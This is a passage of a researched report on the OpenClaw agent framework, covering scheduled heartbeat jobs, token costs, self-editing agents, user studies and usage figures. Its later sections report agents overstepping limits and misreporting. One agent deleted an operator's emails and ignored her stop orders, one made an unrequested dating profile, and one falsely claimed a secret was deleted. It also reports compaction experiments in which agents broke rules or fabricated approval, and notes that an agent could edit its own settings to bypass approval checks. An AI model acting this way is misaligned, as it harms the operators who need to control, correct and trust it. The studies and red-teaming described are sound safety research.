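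*The Lobster in the Machine*, from the United Nations University, describes an agent that either messages its operator or quietly confirms that all is well. To confirm, the model replied with a fixed code word, which the framework deleted. In the spring version, the heartbeat ran without sending anything to a chat app by default, so the operator had to choose where alerts should go. The web chat hid the heartbeat prompts and all-clear replies, but the transcript on disk could still contain them for operators who thought to check.

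By late November 2026 the project had replaced this feature. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, an upgrade tool turns each old heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job that the operator can edit, and saves the old checklist as a backup. New installations get one job called "Proactive check". It also runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider supplies a different interval, waits until the agent is idle, and reports to the operator in a private message. If the operator deletes the job, OpenClaw does not recreate it. The running software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md, so if an operator follows a guide from the spring and writes a checklist there, it will not reach the model.

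Other jobs can run at a set time, at regular intervals or on a calendar pattern. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes two more kinds, which respond to events. One runs when a particular command finishes, and the other monitors the output of a program that keeps running, such as a website's error log. The agent can create jobs itself during a chat. For some repeating jobs, it can also propose the time of the next check, within limits set in the job. If an operator asks for a repeating check without giving an interval, the agent can choose one between a minute and an hour.

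Jobs persist when the Gateway restarts, so an instruction typed once in November can still trigger actions in January, after the operator has forgotten it. To stop a job, the operator has to disable it or stop the Gateway; closing the chat app has no effect.

### What a day of heartbeats costs

A heartbeat every 30 minutes makes 48 calls to the model a day, if each needs only one call. The cost depends mostly on how much text is sent with each call. OpenClaw's figures were about 100,000 tokens for a heartbeat with the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 for one in a fresh session. The fresh-session figure looks low compared with the prompt in MacAgentBench, which was about 8,000 tokens before any conversation. However, an option to leave out most of the workspace files would reduce the total.

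Prices differ greatly between models. The table uses a price of $5 per million tokens sent and leaves out the cost of the reply, which is very short when nothing needs attention.

| What each heartbeat sends | Tokens per call | Tokens per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation history | 100,000 | 4,800,000 | $24.00 |
| A prompt like the one in MacAgentBench, no history | 8,000 | 384,000 | $1.92 |
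| Fresh session, upper estimate | 5,000 | 240,000 | $1.20 |
| Fresh session, lower estimate | 2,000 | 96,000 | $0.48 |

At the top rate, an agent that finds nothing to do for 30 days costs $720, or $24 a day. That daily cost is more than the $14.40 that Xiao calculated for a fifty-step AutoGPT task in 2023, even though the assumed price per token is a sixth of what GPT-4 cost then. Heartbeats also keep adding to the bill until somebody changes the schedule, whereas an AutoGPT task cost nothing more once it ended.

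The real figure could be higher or lower. A heartbeat that checks an inbox needs at least two model calls, one to request the messages and one to judge them, which alone would double the top figure to $48. But many providers charge less for text that repeats the start of a recent request, and OpenClaw puts its most stable text first to make use of this discount. Limiting heartbeats to between 9 am and 10 pm would cut them from 48 to 26 a day. Some operators paid nothing, because the framework skipped the call if HEARTBEAT.md existed but was empty. OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* contained only a comment for this reason. The newer Proactive check also skips an empty checklist, but it still runs if the checklist is missing.

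The OpenClaw project also suggested using a cheaper model for heartbeats, such as a very small local one. This fits badly with its warning that small models are more vulnerable to prompt injection. A heartbeat that scans an inbox is a poor use for such a model because it reads strangers' messages while the operator may be asleep.

Frequent heartbeats affect privacy as well as cost. If the agent uses a rented model and sends the full history with each heartbeat, the provider receives the conversation again every half hour, even on days when the operator types nothing.

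### An agent that can edit itself

OpenClaw can change its own behaviour without changing the model's parameters. What it changes is the text and code around the model.

The simplest way for an agent to change its own future instructions is to edit the workspace. During the heartbeat period, OpenClaw told operators that they could ask the agent in chat to rewrite HEARTBEAT.md, or add a standing instruction to replace the checklist whenever it became stale. Under that standing instruction, the agent set its own future tasks, and the operator might never read them. The newer scheduled jobs each have a private notepad that works similarly. The agent can update the notes for the job it is running, but this doesn't give it access to other jobs.

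An agent can also write new skills. If a skill in the workspace has the same name as one that came with OpenClaw, the framework uses the workspace version, so the agent can replace a built-in skill with its own without deleting the original.

Agents with command-line access can install programs too. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that studies how AI models work, runs several OpenClaw agents on rented servers. The lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* reports that the agents install the tools they need, fix bugs they run into and write down what they learn.

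OpenClaw's settings are partly protected. The prompt described in its documentation includes instructions for inspecting and changing them, and for updating the software only when the user explicitly asks. The tool for changing settings blocks changes to those that control whether shell commands need approval. However, an agent with unrestricted command-line access has much the same power over files as its operator, so it could in principle edit the settings file directly. The prompt also gives the location of OpenClaw's manual and source code, where the agent could find out how to do this.

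The agent is more useful because it can edit files, which lets corrections last, but errors can last too. A misunderstanding in AutoGPT usually ended with the run. In OpenClaw, a false line in MEMORY.md is loaded into the model's context in every private session until somebody removes it, and nothing in particular indicates that the line is false.

### Two identical downloads after a month

Suppose a landlord and a student install the same release of OpenClaw on the same day and pay to use the same model. At first their agents differ mainly in name and tone, which each person chose in their first conversation with the agent. A month later, both type "clear my unread email".

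The landlord once complained that a tenant's message had ended up in the archive. The agent recorded in MEMORY.md that tenants' emails stay in the inbox until the landlord has answered them, and it wrote a skill that files invoices by property. It now archives the advertisements, sorts the invoices and leaves eleven messages in the inbox.

The student said in the first week that newsletters were junk. The agent saved this as "delete bulk mail", which is broader than the student meant. The agent empties the inbox in a few minutes, deleting a notice that the exam office sent to every student in the department.

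The downloaded code could be identical in both cases. The difference came from a few lines of text that neither operator had to write. Real installations would differ more over time, since their operators choose different models, permissions and scheduled jobs, and some update every few days while others never do. Even two copies with the same files can act differently, because there is usually some randomness in how models generate text.

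To find out why the student's agent deleted the notice, an investigator would need the workspace, the transcript, the list of jobs, the software version and the name of the model. By default, the OpenClaw Foundation receives only the version. The model provider may have the best record outside the student's computer, because each request contained the relevant files as they were when it was sent. But if the provider deletes requests after 30 days, the conversation in which the student called newsletters junk could already be gone.

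Tests of new OpenClaw installations cannot show how an agent behaves after long use. Fu and colleagues gave every task a clean virtual Mac and destroyed it afterwards. This made the comparison between models fair, but it also meant that no agent in the test had a month of its own notes to follow.

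## What OpenClaw users say they do with it

Tests on freshly installed agents leave out months of ordinary use, but people who use an agent for that long often write about it. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 73,093 first-person accounts of OpenClaw from Reddit to find out what mattered to users and whether they got it. There is less evidence about which tasks the agents performed.

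### How a million posts became 73,093 accounts

Ma and colleagues searched Reddit for the names OpenClaw, Clawdbot and Moltbot between 31 January and 26 April 2026. They found 1,100,308 items, of which 38,753 were original posts and the rest comments. A language model classified 187,479 of the items as first-person experience and the rest as second-hand observation or text with too little detail to judge.

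OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then chose one excerpt from each remaining post and labelled it with the value at stake, the part of the agent involved, whether the value was "met", and any consequence for the user. For example, if an absolute beginner wrote that they did not know where to start, the value was universal usability, the part was installation and setup, and the verdict was "not met". The researchers discarded posts that lacked a value, a part or a verdict, along with about 700 whose value was not on their list, which left less than 7% of the original material.

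In this method, a value is something a person considers important in life. The researchers took 12 of the 21 values from an existing list in design research and added nine for agents, such as affordability and dependability. They sorted all 21 into six groups. The shares of posts in this table are approximate, calculated from other percentages in the paper.

| Group | What the posts concern | Share of posts | Value met |
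|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable Operation | Whether the agent works reliably and can be repaired | 25% | 46.9% |
| Autonomous Operation | The user's own goals and peace of mind while the agent acts | 24% | 77.3% |
| Affordable Operation | Money, tokens and other resources | 23% | 47.9% |
| Bounded Reach | What the agent may access, and who controls that | 10% | 44.4% |
| Reviewability | Whether users can see, approve and answer for what it does | 10% | 53.9% |
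| Equitable Access | Who can get the agent working at all | 9% | 42.8% |

### What users wanted, and whether they got it

Autonomy was the most common single value, at 19.9% of posts, followed by dependability at 19.8%. Autonomy here means the user's ability to pursue their own goals, so the 77.3% in the table does not measure how well agents acted alone. Most of these users were pleased because the agent had taken over some of their work. One wrote that the time needed to run a small software business had fallen from eight hours a week to 45 minutes.

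People who wrote about dependability were less happy. One user's agent kept proposing a plan but never carried it out, however often the user approved it. Another warned that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", leaving unfinished work that looked finished. AutoGPT users had similar trouble in 2023. In the posts that Ma and colleagues read closely, people rarely gave up on OpenClaw after such failures, and instead tried another model or gave the agent easier work.

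Users complained most consistently about cost. The labelling scheme divides the agent into 18 parts, and the part covering tokens, quotas and bills had the lowest rate of met values, at 35.3%. Users objected less to the price than to charges for work they had not asked for, such as heartbeats when there was nothing to do. One agent used 2.88 million tokens in half an hour to play a song on YouTube, change the volume and look up some usage figures. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost $14.40, the same as Xiao's fifty-step AutoGPT task.

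Bounded Reach was met in 44.4% of cases. The other 55.6% included cases where a user felt the value was under threat, or wanted it and could not get it, so the figure does not show how often agents broke into something. One user was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools", which counts as a problem although nothing had happened. According to Ma and colleagues, posts about risk mostly described access that the user had granted rather than damage the user had suffered. People also have little reason to post that their files are still private.

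The consequences that users reported call for similar caution. Values were met in 76.1% of posts about time and 67.7% of posts about whether the task got done, but in only 34.7% of posts about the burden of cost and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. Part of this gap comes from the labels, since anyone who describes a cost as a burden is probably complaining. The low figures still show that a user could be unhappy with the cost even when the task got done, which a test that measures only task completion would miss.

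### Users who gave their agents more access

One of the researchers read 240 excerpts, 20 from each of twelve combinations of value group and consequence, to find out how people described these experiences. Several satisfied users in the Autonomous Operation group were expanding what the agent could do. One was arranging "a phone number, and access to a debit card with access to capital". Another, who had no coding knowledge, wanted the agent to open programs and search the web. A third had it write a script that paid for parking at times when the user used to get tickets. For one user, the biggest improvement came from letting the agent improve its own environment.

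The phone number and the debit card would change who could interfere with the agent. Many websites verify new customers by sending a code to their phone, so an agent with its own number could open accounts its operator didn't know about. With a card, it could pay for them. The bank could refuse a payment or cancel the card, and the phone company could disconnect the number, but neither would see the instructions that led to the purchase. A model provider might see those instructions and could suspend the API key, but that would not recover money already spent.

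The number of people who extend access like this is unknown. Only 40 of the 240 excerpts came from the Autonomous Operation group, and they were included to show how users talked, so they can't be used to estimate a percentage. Other excerpts describe users restricting access. One user ran OpenClaw on a rented Amazon server to keep it away from personal files, and another gave each agent a separate virtual machine. A third planned to use only local models for internal material.

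One user had set up their agent to check senders' Telegram identities, and it refused a request after doing so. An operator who trusts such a precaution may feel safe connecting more accounts to the agent.

### Why approval so rarely came up

About 2.7% of the posts were about human oversight, meaning approval steps, confirmation prompts and other points where a person can intervene. Another 3% or so were about logs and other ways of seeing what the agent had done. The Reviewability group is larger than either because it also includes posts about other parts of the agent that touch on transparency, accountability or consent.

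Some operators may not have mentioned human oversight because their approval steps worked and gave them nothing to write about. Others may have switched approval off or never considered it. Among the posts that did concern human oversight, the value was met in 67.7%, compared with 54.6% for all posts. But when users mentioned the effort of supervising the agent as a consequence, the value was met in only 29.4%, and it was mostly unmet in all six groups.

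Users tended to like supervision through limits they set before a run and records they could read afterwards. One person had an agent approach websites about guest articles, and it objected to a topic outside the person's expertise because of instructions given in advance. Another user had one standing rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", and only had to decide whether to send them.

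Approval requests in the middle of a run annoyed people. One user with a Mac Mini kept getting permission requests for things they had already told the agent to do. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared, and had to keep a browser open elsewhere to authorise each step. Someone in that position has a strong reason to turn approval off altogether.

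Ma and colleagues propose that an approval should remain valid within the scope the user gave it, and that approval requests should arrive through the chat app the agent already uses. This would remove much of the irritation, but it would also bring back a weakness of AutoGPT's "y -5" option, which had the operator approve commands before the model had written them. A lasting approval for "sending email to customers" covers bad messages as well as sensible ones, so its safety depends largely on how narrowly the user can define it.

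*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) started from a separate collection of more than 25,000 Reddit posts in 13 OpenClaw forums and kept 162, or about 0.6%, as relevant to security. That is far below the 10% in the Bounded Reach group, but Ma and colleagues counted any post in which access, privacy or ownership was the main concern, whereas this paper matched reports to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The 162 posts, together with 180 reports from GitHub, yielded 543 suggestions for making an installation safer.

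### How much weight the percentages can bear

Ma and colleagues counted posts, not people, because they had no stable record of who wrote each post. A user who complained ten times would appear ten times. Their results are therefore percentages of posts, and do not show that 77.3% of users were satisfied.

Reddit users are also not typical of OpenClaw users, and those who posted in the first months were early adopters. People who used the agent but had nothing to report are missing, as are most of those who use other languages or other sites. Some posts may be advertising. Two of the 24 quotations that illustrate the paper's themes recommend a product called Run Lobster, and its name appears in both as "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)". The researchers could not check what anyone's agent had done because they had only the user's description.

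The labels contain errors too. In a trial on 50 posts, one in ten of the posts the first filter kept did not belong, and it missed about 22% of the posts that did. For the later labels, six people working in pairs checked 400 posts. GPT-5 mini's choice of value matched theirs in 94% of decisions, and its label for whether the value was met matched in 99%. It was much less accurate on rare values, which brought its score down to 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that weights all values equally.

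Even the good results probably overstate the model's accuracy. The checkers saw its labels before choosing their own, which makes agreement more likely, and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to refine their definitions. Errors of this size could easily account for the difference between 44.4% for Bounded Reach and 42.8% for Equitable Access, but probably not for the gap of more than 30 points between either group and Autonomous Operation.

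### Which tasks they describe

The 73,093 accounts were labelled for values rather than tasks, so they cannot be used to count how many people use OpenClaw for email or programming. The quotations give only scattered examples. One user had built a bot to trade on temperatures, "with mixed results". Another had replaced sales software costing $3,900 a year with OpenClaw and Claude Code, which together cost $40 a month. A third ran OpenClaw as an assistant for their immediate family.

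Collections of testimonials add detail, though they over-represent people who like the product. The Nuanced Perspective's *How Are People Using OpenClaw?* describes a briefing that arrives at 8 every morning with the day's calendar, unread work messages, overnight software failures, the weather and the commute. It also quotes a user who has the agent research and build documents, manage a diary and work on coding projects from a phone. *Agents Unleashed*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions agents that organised schedules, monitored coding sessions and posted to personal websites and newsletters.

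In April 2026, a user posted a less excited account on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The user mainly used OpenClaw as an everyday chatbot on WhatsApp, but also had it track calories and workouts and remember bills and birthdays. The agent had little access beyond a few skills that could read some data but not change it. The user reported no tenfold gain in productivity and called the agent "just handy", but valued being able to keep its memory in files and take it to another model later.

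Published skills give a rough measure of what people use OpenClaw for. For *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026) collected 26,502 skills published on ClawHub by 18 March 2026 and sorted them by keyword. More than 30% were developer tools, and the next largest category had 12.1%. Product work accounted for 10.1%, design for 9.2% and marketing for 6.2%.

Skills in English tended to be technical building blocks, such as browser automation, code generation and connections to other software. Skills in Chinese more often had a specific end use, such as making videos, running social media accounts or providing financial services. This part of the analysis included more than four times as many English skills as Chinese ones, so the overall figures mostly describe skills published in English.

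These counts cover only published skills, and the people who publish skills are disproportionately programmers. Someone who only wants a reminder on Friday can use OpenClaw's built-in scheduler without visiting ClawHub. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), a study of skills for software engineering, had to collect ClawHub's categories again on 20 June because ClawHub revised them during the study. Among the software engineering skills, Development was the largest category with 723, ahead of Integrations and Automation.

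Downloads should be a closer measure of use, but many apparently never led to an installation. Hu and colleagues found that most skills had between 30 and 60 downloads and that fewer than 10% had passed 1,000. If half of the 26,502 skills had 30 downloads each, the total would be close to 400,000, yet Hu and colleagues reported only a little over 150,000 installations in ClawHub's first three months. Security scanners, researchers and people downloading the same skill twice could all add to the download count.

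RentAMac, a company with a commercial interest in OpenClaw users, lists download counts for the most popular skills. Skill Vetter, which checks other skills, has about 256,000 downloads on its list. The list also includes a GitHub skill, with about 189,000; Gog, which connects to Google's email and calendar, with about 185,000; and a weather skill, with about 160,000. This fits the testimonials about coding, email and morning briefings. But the ranking changes over time. Rotifer, which scans skills for risky code, reported that ClawHub had removed the most downloaded skill, with 311,000 downloads, from its download data, along with the third most downloaded. Anyone who had already installed either skill could have kept using it.

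Surveys so far have not asked users which tasks they give OpenClaw. In March 2026, Du surveyed 436 people who had used the agent for *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (2026). Students made up 42% of them, academics and researchers 21%, and people working in industry 37%. They mostly intended to keep using OpenClaw (an average of 3.90 on a five-point scale) and were mildly worried about privacy (3.21). Du recruited through a survey company and online communities for AI tools, so the large share of students may reflect who answers such surveys more than who runs OpenClaw.

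For *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), researchers watched students use OpenClaw in a laboratory. The researchers chose all five tasks and filled the computer with invented tuition statements, meeting notes and internship offers. This protected the students' privacy and made their reactions comparable, but it cannot show what they would choose to do with OpenClaw at home.

A company that runs the whole agent can study sessions directly instead of relying on what users say. For *How people are using Claude Cowork*, Anthropic used an automated system to sort a sample of sessions with its own work agent into 20 kinds of work. The OpenClaw Foundation doesn't have session data to classify this way. A model provider could in principle classify the prompts that OpenClaw users send it, but its figures would cover only its own customers.

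### What OpenRouter can count

Many journalists and bloggers have judged the popularity of agents by figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. An operator can switch between models with one OpenRouter account instead of registering with each provider. The requests go through OpenRouter's servers, so the company can count the tokens.

OpenRouter identifies which app sent a request by a label that the app attaches to it. According to OpenRouter's *App Attribution*, the label contains the app's web address, and an app that does not send one will not appear in the rankings. A framework developer can build the label into the software, so that operators send it automatically. The label does not show what the request was for.

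OpenClaw led OpenRouter's *Personal Agents Rankings* by a wide margin for the first part of 2026. An early snapshot, which doesn't specify the period it covers, lists 797 billion tokens for OpenClaw and 14 billion for Hermes Agent, a rival open-source agent that the AI company Nous Research released on 25 February.

By May, Hermes Agent had overtaken OpenClaw in daily token use. The Technology Express' *Hermes Agent Surpasses OpenClaw in AI Agent Usage* (2026) reports that Hermes Agent was processing 224 billion tokens a day on 10 May, compared with 186 billion for OpenClaw. Hermes Agent had briefly reached 271 billion earlier that month. OpenClaw still had the higher total, with 9.17 trillion tokens since its launch compared with 6.35 trillion for Hermes Agent, according to RoboRhythms' *Hermes Agent Just Took OpenClaw's OpenRouter Top Spot* (2026).

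The gap then widened quickly. On 26 May, the daily figures were 629 billion tokens for Hermes Agent and 154 billion for OpenClaw, as the blogger Captain Jack Smith reported in *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* Another view on the same day showed 9.9 trillion for Hermes Agent and 6.25 trillion for OpenClaw. OpenClaw's number there is almost 3 trillion lower than its all-time total from two weeks before, so this view must cover a shorter period.

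Between 10 and 26 May, OpenClaw's daily use fell by 32 billion tokens while Hermes Agent's rose by 405 billion. People who switched from OpenClaw to Hermes Agent could account for most of that rise only if they also began using far more tokens than before. Some may have done so. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, also from DeepLearning.AI, mentions complaints that Hermes Agent uses tokens less efficiently.

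The same number of tokens can come from very different numbers of people. An OpenClaw agent that sends its full history with every heartbeat may use 4.8 million tokens a day before it does any work, while one that starts each heartbeat in a fresh session may use as few as 96,000. It would take about 39,000 agents of the first kind to use OpenClaw's 186 billion daily tokens, or more than 1.9 million of the second. One person can also run several agents, and a business with a badly configured loop can use more tokens than many hobbyists combined.

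The totals don't show what people use the agents for, either. A million tokens might come from a useful research report, an agent retrying a broken command all night, or an attempt to defraud someone. As Smith points out, the rankings also leave out models that run locally and requests that go directly to a provider rather than through OpenRouter. If an agent's users moved from OpenRouter to local models, its popularity would seem to fall even if all of them used it more.

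### Moltbook, where people could pose as agents

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents could post, comment and vote while people could only read, seemed to offer a direct view of what agents did. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and most of its agents ran on OpenClaw. An operator gave an agent the site's instructions and claimed ownership of the agent by posting on X. According to Schlicht, the agent then checked the site about every half hour, which was also OpenClaw's default heartbeat interval.

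Within days, readers were sharing posts in which agents discussed religion, their own existence and forming a union. In one widely shared post, an agent encouraged others to create their own encrypted language. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress would escape human control. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the site one of the most incredible things he had seen that resembled a science-fiction takeoff.

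But at first Moltbook could not check whether an AI had written a post. Agents posted by sending commands to the site, and the commands were listed in public instructions. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, copied them and posted as an agent himself. Mike Peterson of The Mac Observer found that most of the viral screenshots resulted from direct human intervention, and other journalists linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote. For a time, an unsecured database also let outsiders take control of any agent on the site.

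Even when an account really belonged to an agent, its operator could have told it what to write. Without such instructions, a model trained on large amounts of social media and science fiction can still produce an anxious post about its own existence by continuing a familiar pattern. Readers saw the same kind of text in every case. The programmer Simon Willison thought the agents were acting out science-fiction scenarios from their training data, though he also took the site as evidence that agents had become much more capable.

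Moltbook's membership figures were also an unreliable count of users. In February, the security company Wiz found that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. On 6 June, the site listed nearly 2.9 million agents and had verified human owners for about 207,000 of them, or 7%.

In February, Moltbook introduced a test to keep people out. Posters had to solve a math puzzle about lobsters, written in scrambled text that a language model could read much faster than a person. This stopped people from posting by hand, but they could still write a short program that gave the puzzle to an AI and then posted whatever they liked. Karpathy later called the site "a dumpster fire". Meta bought it in March.

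If a post came from a real OpenClaw agent, the transcript on the operator's computer would usually show whether a person had dictated it, but Moltbook's readers could see only the post.

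## An emptied inbox and an unrequested dating profile

In February 2026, two operators of OpenClaw agents found out what their agents were doing only after the agents had started, even though both operators had full access to them. One agent deleted email it had been told to leave alone, and the other signed its operator up for a dating site.

### The inbox of Meta's alignment director

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs and works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She tried OpenClaw for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well, and then connected her real one. In posts on X that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she says she told the agent to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to".

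The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue's screenshot shows its commands appearing between her own messages in her chat app. The commands used Gog, the popular skill for Google's email. The model had labelled one a "nuclear option" that would "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a keep list. It had labelled another "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted it, in her words "like I was defusing a bomb". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped the agent there by forcing all the running programs to close. The agent later acknowledged breaking the instruction and apologised,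 according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*.

TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a security paper, says the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the agent's label for its own command excluded recent messages and those on the keep list. The label also used the word "trash", which suggests that the emails went to Gmail's bin, where people can normally recover them for 30 days.

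### How a summary can lose a rule

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and the agent lost her instruction in the process. *Compaction* is the usual name for condensing a conversation that nears the limit of the context window. By default, OpenClaw summarises only the older part and keeps the most recent messages as they are. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it.

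Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created Yue's incident in *Lost in Context Compaction* with an inbox of 460 emails of about 340 tokens each. The operator asks for suggestions about what to delete and adds "don't act until I tell you to", which takes up about ten tokens. If compaction starts at 100,000 tokens, the agent has read roughly 290 emails by then. In the paper's wider tests, compaction shortened conversations of this length 182-fold on average, which would leave about 550 tokens.

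A summary that short mostly has room for what the agent needs to continue working. It might record that the user wants promotions and old notifications deleted, that the agent has reviewed 290 of 460 emails, and that it should continue with the rest. This is nearly right, except that the user wanted suggestions about what to delete. When the operator next types "keep going", deleting the promotions looks like the obvious next step. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

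Keeping the recent messages doesn't preserve an instruction typed at the start, because it is the oldest part of the conversation. OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important notes to its memory files before compaction, but the model decides what counts as important.

If Yue was right, she had learned little about the real inbox from her weeks of testing. Fifty emails of the size in the example total about 17,000 tokens. A conversation about them would probably never need compaction, so the rule would stay in the model's context the whole time.

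### Whether compaction was the cause

Yue inferred that compaction was the cause. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, says she "believes" it was responsible. Ying and colleagues present this as fact based on press coverage, and they give the lost rule as "Do not delete any emails", which is not what she typed. OpenClaw saves each compaction summary in the session transcript, so Yue could check whether the summary included the rule. The screenshot doesn't show that part of the transcript.

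Experiments can at least show whether the explanation is plausible. Wang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with the summarising instructions from Pi, the agent software inside OpenClaw. They ran the inbox task 20 times up to the point of compaction and continued each run five times, with phrases such as "Keep going" that did not authorise any deletion. The agent's delete tool required no separate approval.

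The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations whose summary left out the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8%). These percentages are rough, because the 100 continuations share only 20 summaries.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, which cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. An agent can therefore break a rule it has just received, so a lost instruction is not the only possible cause of what happened to Yue.

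The same problem affects other models and other kinds of rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do what the rules forbade. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of runs, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. Chen set a tight limit on the length of the summaries, which makes them more likely to omit a rule.

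Chen then had some models continue from other models' summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, so its good record came mostly from writing better summaries. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for house rules, such as a spending limit, and by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not destroying a company's live database. Models learn in training to be wary of destructive actions like that, but not of deleting an old newsletter, so a rule like Yue's works only while it stays in the text.

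Stronger models lose rules as well. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming jobs in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). One set of jobs came with three rules against cheating, and on average about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real people working with coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to recover the state of its work, but it may have no other copy of a rule typed in chat.

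Compaction is therefore a likely cause of the deletions, but it doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored Yue's orders to stop. OpenClaw keeps the newest messages in a conversation word for word, and the orders were among them. They may not have reached the model in time. Depending on a setting, OpenClaw can hold a new message until the current run ends, and a run that loops until an inbox is clear may take a while. The model may also have received the orders and carried on, and the transcript would show which of these happened.

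### Joining "other platforms"

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student and startup founder in California, told the news agency AFP that he had set up OpenClaw because he "wanted to explore its capabilities". *Hot bots* (2026), AFP's report in The Star, says he instructed the agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. He later found it screening potential dates for him, though this did not break any rule he is known to have given it.

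Luo's agent had made him a profile on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for partners on behalf of their operators. Nectar AI built the site after other programmers had launched an experimental one under the same name. The profile described Luo as someone who would build you a custom AI tool and then "take you on a midnight ride to watch the city lights". Luo said he was looking for love, but the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". The profile had not led to a match.

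Luo had authorised sign-ups in general terms. MoltMatch is a platform open to agents, and its name resembles Moltbook's, so a literal reading of his instruction covers opening an account there. But the agent then wrote a public description of Luo as a romantic partner and began choosing among other people, which is much harder to read into the instruction. He hadn't asked for a dating profile, and he had no chance to correct it before strangers could read it.

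O'Dell's AutoGPT agent had similarly overstepped with its restaurant booking, but someone who tells an agent to try some websites is much less likely to want it to find them a partner. The instruction was broad, and the agent that made the dating profile guessed its purpose without asking.

The same report describes a worse case on the site, and people have sometimes confused the two. A popular profile under the name June Wu used photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers both cases in its incident database under *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw, but Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that a person had probably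 linked an agent to a fake X account containing Chong's photos. If he is right, the profile was the result of a human impersonating Chong rather than an agent acting unexpectedly.

### Twenty researchers and six live agents

Incidents like these make the news because they are striking, so they cannot show how OpenClaw agents usually behave. Researchers could see more of what happened in later studies of the agents.

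For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a team at Bau Lab and other institutions ran six OpenClaw agents on rented servers and gave them email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted command-line access. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks making requests of the agents and trying to break them.

One researcher emailed a secret to Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she insisted, it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this twice, and Ash wiped the email setup on its own machine. Its owner had to reinstall the email setup. Ash claimed that the secret was gone, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email company's website.

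Ash also gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number but handed over the full email that contained it. Two agents told to keep answering each other did so for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost only about 30 cents at $5 per million, but the conversation had no built-in end.

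Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur. They also recorded unsuccessful attempts to make the agents fail, including a request for help faking an email's sender, which the agent refused. They were surprised by how little the agents did on their own initiative. Even when told to act independently, the agents usually asked for detailed instructions, although faults in OpenClaw's scheduler may have contributed to this. Luo's agent, which joined a dating site without being asked, doesn't fit that pattern.

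### OpenClaw against a commercial rival

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, September 2026) does provide rates, from a test in which the company Wajo AI compared OpenClaw with its own assistant, Fo. Both worked in a simulated world of shops, clinics, contractors and acquaintances, with working websites and inboxes. A simulated user answered any questions the assistants asked.

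The test had 104 errands, such as buying a gift within a budget, and 60 traps meant to get the assistant to do something the user had not agreed to. It also had 147 control tasks in which the user had agreed and the assistant was right to go ahead, so an assistant could not score well by refusing everything. Each system attempted every task three times. OpenClaw ran as installed, with its own tools and instructions. For comparison, three models ran with Fo's tools and one sentence of instructions.

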